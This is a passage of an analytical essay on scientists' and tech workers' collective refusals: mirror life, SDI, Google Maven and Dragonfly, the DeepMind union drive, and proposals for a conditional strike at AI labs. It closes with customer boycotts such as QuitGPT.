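Biologists have recently tried something similar with mirror life, cells built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in all known organisms. Mirror bacteria might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants. In a 299-page report in December 2024, a group of scientists asked colleagues to stop working towards mirror life and funders to stop paying for it, according to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025). Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life'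 Research* reports that Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist, had herself taken early steps towards a mirror cell before biosecurity experts began asking her about it.

Several American funders have since said that they will not support attempts to create mirror life, and UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a global moratorium. Britain's main public funder has only added the subject to its guidance on research that people might misuse, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Scientists have given up little so far by halting this work, because a mirror cell was probably 10 to 30 years away even if work had continued, according to BBC Science Focus. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* also quotes scientists who doubt that anyone could make one soon. The halt does not cover every step towards a mirror cell. Biologists still make individual mirror molecules,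 some of which may be useful as medicines, but the WHO warns in its *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) that larger sets of mirror components could open the way to a living cell.

### The pledge against "Star Wars"

President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), better known as Star Wars, was a research programme for a shield against nuclear missiles. In 1985 physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began asking colleagues to promise not to seek or accept SDI money. They hoped to turn Congress and the public against the programme, according to the pledge's text, reproduced by the American Physical Society.

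By May 1986 about 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed. They included 57% of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists' 'Star Wars' Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*. But the SDI office said its university division had received 3,000 unsolicited proposals in the first months of that year and had money for only 10% of them. If so, the office could have spent its whole budget even if nine out of ten applicants had withdrawn, though perhaps on weaker research.

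The programme's chief scientist, James Ionson, claimed that most signatories worked in fields that SDI did not need. He had reason to play down the boycott, but Lisbeth Gronlund, one of its organisers, conceded that many people were still willing to do the work. Universities could also receive military money indirectly. LeRoy, writing in the activist magazine *Science for the People* in 1988, described a research centre outside Houston that split military projects into classified and unclassified parts and passed the unclassified ones to universities. He wrote that many professors and students did not know that the Pentagon was paying for their research.

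Some critics of SDI also disliked the boycott. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Ruina expressed deep doubts about the programme but urged extreme caution about restricting university research and pressuring colleagues. At Cornell, some opponents of the programme at first wanted to ban SDI research from the campus but then backed off. A university vice-president told Physics Today that he thought they had seen the danger of letting politics decide what people could study.

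The pledge may have done more to show Congress that experts doubted the project than to deprive it of researchers. David Mermin, a Cornell physicist, argued that Congress would take every application for SDI money as a sign that scientists believed in the project. Congress gave the programme less than Reagan asked for, but the budget still grew in the mid-1980s. By 1993 the United States had spent about $30 billion on it without building the shield. Technical difficulties and the end of the Cold War could explain that outcome even if the boycott had no effect.

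### Google and KAIST in 2018

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out people and objects in drone footage. Google's part was worth at least $9 million and could grow to $250 million a year, according to one internal email. In April 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract. About 4,000 eventually signed it, roughly 5% of the workforce. About a dozen resigned, and a group of engineers refused to build a security feature that Google needed to win more classified work.

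Google told its staff on 1 June that it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. A week later Pichai promised that the company would not design AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated international norms. In about two months, employees had won a written rule that covered far more than Maven.

That August, Google employees learned from the press about Dragonfly, a search engine for China that would hide what the Chinese government censored. About 1,400 signed a letter asking for more openness and a say in ethical reviews. Hundreds later publicly called on Google to cancel the project, and several quit, including Jack Poulson, a senior scientist. A Google executive told the Senate in July 2019 that the company had ended Dragonfly.

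The employee protest was one of several pressures on Google to drop Dragonfly. Google's privacy staff had objected to the project, and politicians from both parties, including Vice President Mike Pence, had attacked it. China also might not have let Google back in. Still, if the employee protest was decisive, Dragonfly was a more impressive result than Maven, because Google gave up a chance at a huge market.

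In the biggest Google protest of 2018, about 20,000 employees and contractors walked out over sexual harassment for part of the day on 1 November. An essay in Logic magazine describes the walkout as part of a wider wave of organising by technology workers, but exceptional for its size. Within about a week, Google stopped forcing employees to take harassment complaints to private arbitration instead of court. It did not grant the organisers' demand for an employee representative on the board, which would have reduced managers' power.

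Academics used a similar threat against the Korean institute KAIST, which had opened a centre for military AI with the arms company Hanwha Systems. In April 2018 more than 50 researchers from about 30 countries said that they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or work with them until its president ruled out autonomous weapons that lacked meaningful human control. He replied that KAIST had no plans to build any, and the researchers called off the boycott after five days. The centre stayed open, and if the president was telling the truth, the boycott did not change KAIST's plans.

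### OpenAI in November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within three days more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and brought him back. Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, had offered them all jobs. By 22 November Altman had returned, and three of the four directors who had removed him had left the board.

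In no other case did workers have this much leverage. The directors risked losing almost all their employees, who could start work elsewhere immediately. But the employees wanted the same outcome as OpenAI's investors. Many also had money at stake, because the board's decision had put in doubt a planned share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. The threat is therefore weak evidence of how many of them would leave to stop a product that made their shares valuable.

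### How employers adapted

*$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers' Resistance Guide* (Abdalla, 2025) examines how far such protests had spread, using American newspaper reports of political actions by workers at Google and Microsoft. Abdalla and a colleague narrowed 11,859 articles to 154 and found 153 actions, some by a single person.

| What workers did or protested about | Actions | Share of the total |
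|---|---|---|
| Leaked information to the media anonymously | 33 | 22% |
| Petitioned or argued on internal forums | 33 | 22% |
| Took the employer to court | 25 | 16% |
| Pay, benefits and employment status | 43 | 28% |
| Diversity or discrimination | 24 | 16% |
| War, or support for Palestinians | 22 | 14% |
| Sexual harassment | 15 | 10% |

(The first three rows are types of action and the other four are causes, so one protest can appear in both groups.)

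Reported actions peaked in the late 2010s. Abdalla suggests that punishment may have discouraged later ones, or that newspapers may have lost interest. His list is far from complete. It shares only about 40% of its actions with *Collective Action In Tech*, a public database in which Tan and Nedzhvetskaya had recorded 506 protests across the industry by March 2023.

Abdalla also says that successes have become rarer, but he did not record which of the 153 actions succeeded. His evidence is the contrast between well-known early wins, such as Maven and Dragonfly, and later failures. He blames retaliation and contracts that bar companies from cancelling over workers' objections.

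In April 2024 Google employees occupied offices in New York and California to protest against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. Google fired about 50 people, fewer than one in 3,000 of its staff, and said they had disrupted the workplace. Organisers said some of those fired had not taken part. The contract would have been hard to cancel anyway, since an Israeli finance ministry lawyer had said in 2021 that its terms did not let the companies shut off services because of a boycott.

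A contract clause like this reduces what a company gains by giving in. Suppose a contract brings in $10 million of profit, but keeping it would drive away staff who would cost $12 million to replace. The company does better to cancel. If cancelling also carries a $5 million penalty, the total cost of cancelling rises to $15 million, and the company does better to keep the contract and lose the staff. Dismissals lower the cost of keeping the contract by frightening people who might otherwise have joined the protest.

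Abdalla asked current and recent Google and Microsoft employees who had taken part in protests to compare 37 kinds of action. They tended to rate riskier actions as more effective (correlation 0.58), and they put strikes and disruptive workplace protests near the top for both risk and effectiveness. They thought quitting in protest was much more effective than quitting quietly and only slightly riskier. These are the opinions of a few activists, since only five people completed the full set of comparisons.

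Workers have still won a concession since the crackdown. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after The Guardian reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. Employees had been protesting for more than a year, and the company had fired several of them. Microsoft kept its other work for the Israeli military.

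### What became of the Maven concession

Google's withdrawal may have delayed Maven, but it didn't stop it. The Pentagon continued the programme with other contractors, notably Palantir, in leading roles. The military has reportedly used Maven to choose targets in the Iran war, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*.

In February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and James Manyika, another Google executive, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. Google has since agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for classified work, despite objections from more than 600 employees. DeepMind staff who are trying to unionise want Google to restore the promise.

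Google's promise not to develop AI for weapons lasted six years and eight months. That was a real gain for employees who did not want to work on weapons, though Google took other military contracts during that time. But nobody outside the company could enforce the promise, so Google could drop it once military work became more attractive and its employees were less able to resist.

### What the successful refusals had in common

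| Case | Who took part | Who could grant the demand | What granting it would cost | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT stoppage | Several thousand people at MIT, for a day | MIT and the government | Much of MIT's research income | No immediate change |
| Recombinant DNA | The whole field, for about seven months | The researchers themselves | A short delay | Safety rules |
| Star Wars pledge | More than 6,500 scientists, from 1985 | Congress and the president | A favourite programme of the president's | The programme continued |
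| Maven | About 4,000 signatories and a dozen who quit, over two months | Google | A small contract | Google left and others took over |
| Dragonfly | At least 1,400 signatories and several who quit, over about a year | Google | A possible return to China | Google ended the project |
| KAIST | More than 50 outside researchers, for five days | KAIST | Perhaps nothing | A promise |
| OpenAI | More than 700 employees, for under a week | The board | The directors' control | Altman returned |
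| Nimbus sit-ins | Dozens of employees, for a day | Google and Amazon | Part of $1.2 billion, and a breach of contract | Dismissals |
| Mirror life | Leading researchers and some funders, since 2024 | Researchers and funders | A distant research goal | Funders withdrew |

A narrow demand seems to help, because everyone can tell whether the employer has met it, but it isn't enough. The Star Wars pledge and the Nimbus sit-ins both failed, even though the pledge targeted a single programme and the sit-ins targeted a single contract.

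Scarce skills aren't always enough either. The physicists who boycotted SDI were among the best in the country, but the programme had many more applicants than grants. Google could easily have replaced the dozen people who quit over Maven. It may have been more worried about the thousands who signed the petition, and about AI researchers who would join a competitor instead. At OpenAI, nearly all the employees threatened to quit.

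It also helps if one organisation can meet the protesters' demand on its own. Google could decide by itself to leave Maven, whereas opponents of Star Wars needed Congress to act. But a rival may then take over the work, as happened with Maven. The biologists avoided this in 1974 because the whole field stopped together, and the NIH could later enforce the rules through its grants.

How much the employer had to give up explains the results best. Maven brought in a tiny fraction of Google's revenue, KAIST may have given up nothing, and OpenAI's investors wanted Altman back. Dragonfly is the main exception, but politicians were also pressing Google in that case. Nine cases are too few to separate these influences properly. The list also leaves out people who quietly turned down a project or lost their jobs without news coverage.

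Abdalla argues that when every company does the same objectionable thing, refusing to work is unlikely to change any of them. He wants more workers to leave and build competitors that behave better. Anthropic's founders did something like this when they left OpenAI, partly over safety, and started their own company in 2021, but Anthropic is now in the race that protesters want to stop.

None of these cases involved employees striking for weeks without pay to stop the product that earned their employer most of its money.

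## What a strike at the AI companies would need

The closest anyone has come to such a strike is at Google DeepMind in London, where employees are still trying to win recognition for a union. A strike across several companies exists only as a proposal on an internet forum.

### The union drive at Google DeepMind

The union drive at DeepMind began in February 2025, after Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons. In May 2026, 98% of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) members at DeepMind who voted backed a bid for recognition. The CWU and a second union, Unite, then asked Google to recognise them as representatives of at least 1,000 people at the London office. Fortune (2026) found that there had been no vote of DeepMind's employees in general, so the 98% is weak evidence of how much support the bid has among the whole staff.

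The organisers want Google to stop the Israeli and US militaries from using its AI, set up an independent ethics body and give each employee the right to refuse a project on moral grounds. Staff were also considering "research strikes", which Computer Weekly described as abstaining from work likely to significantly improve core products such as the Gemini assistant. A researcher might keep fixing faults in Gemini but refuse to help train a better version. This is easier to join than a full walkout, but managers might take weeks to notice it because research often goes slowly anyway.

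Google refused to recognise the unions but offered talks through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026) noted that this would delay any legal process to force recognition. The talks made no progress. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report, says John Chadfield of the CWU complained that managers had left the talks to human resources staff, who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". Google says it has acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides.

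On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can require a British employer to recognise a union. They asked it to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot, whose result would bind Google. The ballot had not taken place by 1 December, when *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) put the number of staff the union would represent at 1,200. The organisers need a majority of the votes and hope that over half the office will take part. If 600 people voted, 301 could win recognition for everyone. But 301 people are only a quarter of the office, and some who want a union would not want to strike.

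They could also lose a vote on recognition. In November, staff at the British offices of Rockstar, the maker of Grand Theft Auto, rejected a union by 75.3% to 24.7% on a turnout of 93.2%, according to LBC's *GTA developer Rockstar’s UK staff vote against union recognition deal*. The legal process can be slow too. The CWU applied for recognition at an Apple shop in Cambridge in May 2025, and the Central Arbitration Committee's *Recognition Decision* (2026) went against it more than a year later. But British unions have just gained new rights to enter workplaces. Within days a third union, Prospect, had an agreement to speak to Google's British staff, according to Law360's *Google Inks Deal With Prospect Union Under New UK Rules*.

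### What the union could bargain over

Winning the ballot might not give staff any say over military contracts. The unions formally asked to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, and LBC understood that business strategy was out of scope (*Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise*). British law limits compulsory bargaining to those three subjects, though an employer can agree to discuss more. DeepMind now argues that employees can negotiate over holiday pay and hours but not over which contracts or technologies they work on.

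To call a lawful strike in Britain, a union needs a dispute that is mainly about employment matters, such as working conditions or the duties of a job. In 1977 broadcasting staff threatened to stop the BBC from showing the FA Cup final in South Africa because they opposed apartheid. The Court of Appeal ruled that this was not a trade dispute. Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that it might have become one if the union had asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts. Later judges doubted that a union could turn a political demand into an employment dispute so easily.

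A strike by DeepMind staff for a personal right to refuse military work would be easier to defend than a strike to make Google cancel a contract. A strike for a worldwide pause in AI development would be even harder to defend, because Google could not grant the demand.

### Sofia Liguori and the lifetime ban on criticism

Sofia Liguori, one of the union's organisers and a research engineer who used AI to route electricity more efficiently, has already stopped work on her own. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she began a "personal sick-out" the day after Google announced a classified deal with the Pentagon in April, using sick leave and holiday to avoid working. She resigned in October. "We should have gone on strike this year," she said afterwards, according to HR NEWS's *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*. But she said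 many colleagues accept military work because they think the West must defend itself against Russia and China. A strike over these contracts would probably divide the staff.

Liguori also revealed that her contract forbade her to criticise Google for life. Andreas Kirsch, a senior scientist who had quit earlier that month, published the same clause from an agreement he had signed in 2024. Dozens of current staff discussed it internally, and some posted an emoji that read "1984". On 30 October a Google executive told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left. A few days later Google said that new contracts no longer restricted criticism by former employees, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*. Steinhorn reports that Google is considering changes to existing contracts too.

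British law already overrides such a clause when an employee reports certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger in the public interest. But as one employee pointed out, a clause that nobody can enforce may still intimidate people. The clause would be especially troublesome in a strike, because strikers have to explain in public why they have stopped work. Google made a concession within two weeks, perhaps because it gave up almost nothing by doing so.

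### A pledge that takes effect only if enough others join

A researcher who walks out alone gives up pay and barely slows the company. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race*, posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, proposes that researchers instead make a conditional pledge, which binds them to act only once a stated number of others have made it. This applies the idea behind the companies' conditional pause to their employees.

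The organisers would first survey employees to find out which version of the pledge, if any, they would sign. They would then open a website where people signed with their real names and proved where they worked. Visitors would see a running total for each company under a label such as "Org A", but not the signatories' names. Once at least *N* people at every company had signed, the organisers would publish the names, and the signatories would stop work on making AI more capable for at least *K* months. They could take unpaid leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research. The proposal does not specify *N* or *K*. It suggests including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and two Chinese companies, Alibaba and DeepSeek.

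Whether a strike begins can depend on whether the organisers count signatures across all the companies or at each one. Suppose six companies employ 500 researchers each, and 40% sign at five of them but only 10% at the sixth. That makes 1,050 signatures from 3,000 people, or 35%. The strike begins if the rule requires 30% of all the researchers to sign, but not if it requires 30% at each company, because the sixth has 50 signatures and needs 150.

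Under the pooled rule, the sixth company would keep 90% of its researchers while its rivals lost 40% of theirs. Many people at the other five would hesitate to sign for fear of giving the lead to the company whose staff worried least. The rule for each company prevents this, but it lets 100 people at one company stop a thousand elsewhere from striking. It also gives a company that hopes to profit from the race a reason to discourage its own staff from signing. A compromise would be to require 30% overall and at least 10% at each company, which the signatures in this example would just satisfy.

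Percentages would also be fairer than the fixed number in the original proposal. A threshold of 150 signatures is 30% of the researchers at a company with 500, but only 5% at one with 3,000.

People risk little by signing while a strike looks unlikely, so some would sign to show concern and back out as the total neared the threshold. If half of the 1,050 did so, 17.5% of the researchers would strike instead of 35%. Signatories also have to trust the website, and its proposer admits that there is probably no risk-free way to check a work email address. A leak before the strike began would reveal the signatories to their employers while there were still few of them.

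According to the proposal, even a failed pledge would help the case for regulation by showing that researchers are reluctant to act and that the industry can't be left to regulate itself. But a company could just as well present a low total as evidence that its researchers aren't very worried.

### How much time a strike might gain

Nobody knows how far a strike would slow AI, but a simple model shows what the answer depends on. Assume that the speed of progress varies as the number of researchers raised to a power *a*. If a share *s* of them stops work for *T* months, the progress lost, measured in months at the normal speed, is

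*T* × [1 − (1 − *s*)^*a*].

When *a* is 1, a company that loses 30% of its researchers loses 30% of its progress. When *a* is smaller, it loses less progress, perhaps because the remaining staff take over the most promising projects and the computers keep running. The table shows the delay from a six-month strike for three assumed values of *a*.

| Share of researchers on strike | *a* = 1 | *a* = 0.5 | *a* = 0.2 |
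|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.6 months | 0.3 months | 0.1 months |
| 30% | 1.8 months | 1.0 month | 0.4 months |
| 60% | 3.6 months | 2.2 months | 1.0 month |
| 90% | 5.4 months | 4.1 months | 2.2 months |

A six-month strike by 30% of researchers delays the company's work by about one month if *a* is 0.5 and by less than two weeks if it is 0.2. When *a* is below 1, doubling the size of the strike more than doubles the delay, because the company has fewer people left to cover for the strikers.

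The model also explains why few people would strike without a promise from others. Suppose 900 of 3,000 researchers are already on strike and *a* is 0.5. One more person who stops work for six months delays AI by about 50 minutes. But if that person's signature triggers the pledge, it starts a strike that delays AI by a month.

These figures are for a strike spread evenly across the leading companies. A strike at one company might not delay the most advanced models if a rival was ahead. Strikers might also catch up after returning, using ideas they had during the break and chips the company bought in the meantime. A well-timed strike could have a larger effect, especially if the few people who knew how to run a big training job walked out just before it was due to start. The model also leaves out any laws that strikers persuaded politicians to pass, which might matter more than the lost research.

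### Why automation could weaken a strike

In the same model, automation would weaken a strike. If AI systems did a quarter of the research and kept working throughout, a strike by 30% of the human researchers would remove 22.5% of the total effort, and with *a* at 0.5 the delay would fall from about a month to three weeks. If AI did 80% of the research, the same strike would remove 6% of the effort and cause a delay of five or six days. Automation might also lower *a*, if the researchers still at work could use AI to cover for more of their absent colleagues.

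Strikers who mainly write code would probably have less leverage than they had a few years ago, because Claude may now write over 80% of Anthropic's code. Anthropic has a commercial interest in advertising how much Claude can do, though, and writing code is only part of research. People still have to choose which problems to work on and judge whether the results make sense.

Automation could give a few people more leverage for a while. If Claude writes the code but 50 researchers decide which experiments to run, those 50 may be very hard to replace. They are also likely to be among the company's best-paid and most senior staff, so a campaign would need to win over people with a lot to lose.

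A reader of the LessWrong proposal objected that progress may depend more on the amount of computing power and data than on researchers. The proposer replied that companies still need their researchers, but agreed that their chance to have a major impact "may be closing". DeepMind's union supporters want to organise now for the same reason, before companies can say that machines have made researchers replaceable.

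### What strikers could lose

Employees in Britain have the clearer legal route, if they can establish a trade dispute. Their union would have to hold a strike ballot, which is separate from the vote on recognition. Since February 2026, a union has had to give employers ten days' notice of a strike, and a successful ballot has been valid for 12 months, according to *Dziennikarze BBC poparli strajk w sporze o przymusowe zwolnienia*, a Polish report on a dispute over compulsory redundancies at the BBC. Of the journalists in England, Wales, Scotland and abroad who voted in that dispute, 79% supported a strike and 91% supported "action short of a strike", such as refusing overtime. A research strike would probably count as action short of a strike, which may make it easier to win a vote for one. An employer can still withhold pay from people who do only part of their job.

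American law protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", even without a union. In 1978 the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover political advocacy if it relates to their interests as employees. A protest against the risk of human extinction from AI, or against a war abroad, might fail that test. Staff whom Google fired over the 2024 Nimbus sit-ins complained to the National Labor Relations Board, but HR NEWS found no public report of an outcome.

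American labour law generally does not protect employees who stay at work but refuse some of their tasks. The gentlest form of the pledge, coming to work and doing only safety research, could therefore be riskier for an American researcher than walking out. A full strike is also risky, because in a dispute over its policies an employer can usually hire permanent replacements for the strikers. Senior researchers who count as supervisors have no right to strike under this law.

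Foreign staff who strike could lose their right to live in the country. The LessWrong proposal cites an estimate that about two-thirds of the top AI researchers in the United States were educated elsewhere, though some have since become citizens or permanent residents. Someone who loses a job held on an H-1B work visa has 60 days to find another sponsor. A researcher fired at the start of a six-month strike would have to find one during the strike, and the obvious employers would be other AI companies. British immigration rules make an exception for unpaid absence during a lawful strike, which gives a union in London another reason to make sure its strike is lawful.

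Pay is another obstacle. AI companies often promise employees shares that they receive in stages, as long as they stay. Suppose a researcher is still owed shares worth $1 million and thinks a strike carries a 20% risk of dismissal. The expected loss is $200,000, plus the salary lost during a six-month strike. Employees who revolted at OpenAI in 2023 stood to gain financially from Sam Altman's return, whereas strikers would be trying to delay the products that give their shares value. But highly paid people tend to have savings, so they may be better able to go six months without pay than strikers in most industries.

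Steinhorn links high pay and share options to the weakness of unions in technology. Only 3.7% of American workers in computing and mathematical jobs belong to a union, compared with about 10% of workers elsewhere.

People also fear retaliation, regardless of their legal protections. A DeepMind researcher of Palestinian origin, who belongs to the CWU's technology branch, claims that Google unfairly dismissed them for protesting against its work for the Israeli government. Google disputes this and has told staff that joining a union will not affect their treatment, according to tportal's *Pobuna u Googleovu AI carstvu*.

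DeepMind may be reluctant to fire many people at once. According to Steinhorn's sources, its human resources team worries about losing staff, and the company has made no layoffs in years. The sources also say the technology changes so fast that a new employee's training could be out of date by the time it finished. These sources support the union, so they have a reason to stress its strength. An outsider might need months to learn DeepMind's systems, but an experienced researcher from a rival would need less time.

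### Companies that keep working

A strike at DeepMind alone might win concessions from Google, but AI would advance almost as fast as before because OpenAI and Anthropic would keep training their models. Google might concede because it could hardly withstand losing more researchers. In August 2026 Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) described Google as struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic. Hassabis became DeepMind's chairman that month, and Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, left with several colleagues to start a company.

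Staff at different AI companies might strike for different reasons. One DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that people in the United States worry more about AI's threat to humanity than about contracts with war departments. The same person thought Anthropic's staff were unusually devoted to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, though some were interested in organising. Liguori thinks talk of "rogue" models lets executives avoid responsibility for what they are doing now. A joint strike would need a demand that people with either concern could support, such as a right to refuse work for reasons of conscience. But Google could grant that right and continue training Gemini with the staff who did not use it.

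A six-month strike would also give companies outside it time to catch up. One reader of the conditional pledge estimated in May 2026 that Meta, xAI and DeepSeek were two to five months behind the leaders. If so, the leaders would stay ahead after a one-month delay but not after a year-long halt. The proposal includes the Chinese companies for this reason, although their researchers could get in trouble with the government as well as lose their jobs. The strike might never start if the trigger required enough signatures in China, but without that requirement, American researchers would have to accept that some competitors would keep working.

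### Why more people sign letters

Some of the AI employees who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition in July wanted much more than the international framework it demanded. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared an AI that rapidly improves itself to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that people "must coordinate to slow down the race". Axios reported that his colleague Alex Zhao feared governments might tolerate catastrophic risks if they thought they were falling behind.

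The signatories' employers had little reason to punish them. Chief executives had signed too, and Altman said on a podcast that OpenAI might "have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to prepare. The signatories did not promise to slow AI themselves. They kept their salaries and shares, and anyone on a work visa could sign without giving up a job.

People could also sign without wanting an immediate slowdown. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, separates preparing to slow AI from deciding to slow it. Before the break-in at Hugging Face in July, he would have thought a forced slowdown premature, but he already wanted companies to move people and money into safety work. He also noted that a lot more than 4% of the industry's biggest names had signed. Their signatures give the letter some weight with politicians, who may listen to a famous scientist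 more readily than to a hundred junior engineers, but a strike organiser can't infer from them how many people would stop work.

The survey in the LessWrong proposal could help to show whether employees would strike. Organisers would learn more from asking people whether they would give up six months' pay if 30% of their colleagues did the same than from another petition. But people risk less by answering an anonymous survey than by striking, so organisers should expect fewer to strike than say they would.

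### Whether to stay or leave

Employees who worry about AI could also quit, and several did so publicly in 2026. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic over the danger of extinction. Liguori and Kirsch left DeepMind over military work, and Alex Turner, a safety researcher there, resigned after the company's Pentagon deal.

The argument for staying is that careful people can do more good inside a company, where they see problems early and can influence decisions. If they leave, people who worry less may replace them. Hassabis made a similar choice when he sold DeepMind to Google. At first he wanted formal guarantees of safety, but he came to prefer building trust and having a seat "at the table" when safety questions arose.

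Turner tried to use this kind of influence. He drafted limits on military use for the Pentagon contract, and says that experts in military and surveillance law praised them. He sent the draft to Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff, but nothing came of it. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner recalls that senior managers had insisted Google would not sign the contract, but it then signed without restrictions on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. OECD's *Google DeepMind Researcher Resigns Over Unrestricted Pentagon AI Deal* (2026) also describes a contract that lets the government use Gemini for any lawful purpose. Google said in April that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. The Pentagon has not agreed to be bound by that statement, so it is weaker than a contract term.

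In an article for Transformer, Turner asks what Hassabis's involvement in decisions has achieved, given that he was there for every contract Turner criticises. The question is fair, but an outsider cannot know what Google would have signed without Hassabis. Turner himself thinks he may have made the Pentagon more hesitant. Turner is describing one deal at one company, and employees who quietly prevented something dangerous would seldom be free to talk about it.

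A researcher who resigns is a permanent loss to the company but may go to work for a competitor. At DeepMind, contracts have kept some people out of the industry for up to a year after they leave, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025). Such a clause makes quitting harder for a researcher who wants another job in AI, but it helps one who wants to slow AI down, because no rival benefits from the resignation for a while.

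Resignations can also make a later strike harder. Suppose 150 of a company's 500 researchers are willing to sign the pledge, which just meets the 30% threshold. If the 50 most worried resign, only 100 of the remaining 450, or 22%, are willing to sign. If the company replaces them with people keen to build more powerful AI, the share falls to 20%. The union at DeepMind lost an experienced organiser when Liguori left, although her resignation made the ban on criticism public.

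A researcher who already plans to leave could sign a pledge first and resign if too few others joined. But someone who believes that each month of their work adds to the danger may be unwilling to wait.

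## Boycotts by customers

Customers take a much smaller risk than employees when they protest. Someone who cancels a $20 subscription to ChatGPT keeps their job and can sign up with a rival the same day. A boycott can therefore attract far more people than a strike, although each customer has much less leverage than a striking employee.

### Lost sales and bad publicity

A boycott can hurt a company by reducing its sales or damaging its reputation. In *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements*, Brayden King (2011) looked for signs of both in 133 American boycotts of publicly traded companies from 1990 to 2005. Each had received coverage in at least one of five national newspapers. King cites estimates that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts win some concession.

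That figure is too high for boycotts in general. If newspapers reported only one boycott in ten, and the other nine won nothing, the overall success rate would be 2.5%. Some concessions also do little harm to a company's business. In 2001 Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition boycotted Toyota over an advertisement that showed a Black man with a gold Toyota logo on his tooth. Toyota withdrew the advertisement and promised to spend more with minority-owned businesses, neither of which threatened its car sales.

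Boycotts seldom reduce sales much. In Northwestern IPR's *Do Boycotts Work?*, King explains that people tend to keep their shopping habits even when they criticise a company in public. Some boycotters, such as animal-rights activists who boycott KFC, were never customers.

Boycotts have a clearer effect on share prices. King compared each share's actual return with the return he would have expected from its past behaviour:

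abnormal return = actual return − (*α* + *β* × market return).

Here *α* is the share's usual daily return when the market is flat, and *β* measures how strongly it moves with the market. Over the two days from the announcement of a boycott, the average abnormal return was −0.46%, or a loss of $460 million for a company worth $100 billion. Later newspaper coverage hurt the share price more when the boycott had already been covered heavily. But the average target received fewer than one further article in the following six months, so most boycotts never got enough coverage to have this larger effect.

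Demonstrations and celebrity support brought more coverage, though they had no detectable effect on the initial share price. Coverage seems to help win concessions. King's earlier article, *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, found that companies were more likely to concede when a boycott got a lot of media attention, especially if their reputations had already fallen.

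Companies can also try to improve their image without conceding. McDonnell and King (2013), in *Keeping up Appearances*, counted 221 boycotted companies' press releases about good works, such as charity or environmental projects. The average rose from 2.4 in the six months before a boycott to 3.4 in the six months after. None of the later releases mentioned the boycott. Such publicity may still help campaigners in the long run. McDonnell, King and Soule (2015), in *A Dynamic Process Model of Private Politics*, followed 300 large companies and found that the measures they adopted to defend their image made them more accountable and more receptive to later campaigns.

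### How QuitGPT began

The largest boycott of an AI company so far is QuitGPT, which dozens of left-leaning teenagers and people in their twenties started in late January 2026. Some of these founders had experience in climate campaigns. The group was inspired by a video in which Scott Galloway, a marketing professor, argued that lost subscriptions could unsettle the stock market and so put pressure on President Trump. This account of the campaign's origins comes from Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI users are cancelling their subscriptions after a co-founder's shocking donation* (2026), which relays an MIT Technology Review report.

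The donation in the headline came from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. He and his wife each gave $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a pro-Trump fund, and together they provided almost a quarter of what it raised in the second half of 2025. QuitGPT also objected that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement screened job applicants' résumés with a tool that used an OpenAI model. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* acknowledged that this connection might be tenuous.

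The campaign grew much faster after a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for lethal autonomous operations or mass surveillance of Americans, and the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply risk. At the end of February OpenAI agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. Sam Altman said the deal prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force, according to Common Dreams. As he described them, these limits resembled Anthropic's, but many users saw OpenAI as taking a contract that its rival had refused on principle.

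In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with the non-profit Psst, QuitGPT's organisers say they are "not an anti-AI movement". They want OpenAI's executives to stop giving money to Trump and to political funds backed by big technology companies. They also want the company to ban the use of its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. They have not asked OpenAI to stop training models.

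### What QuitGPT claimed and what others measured

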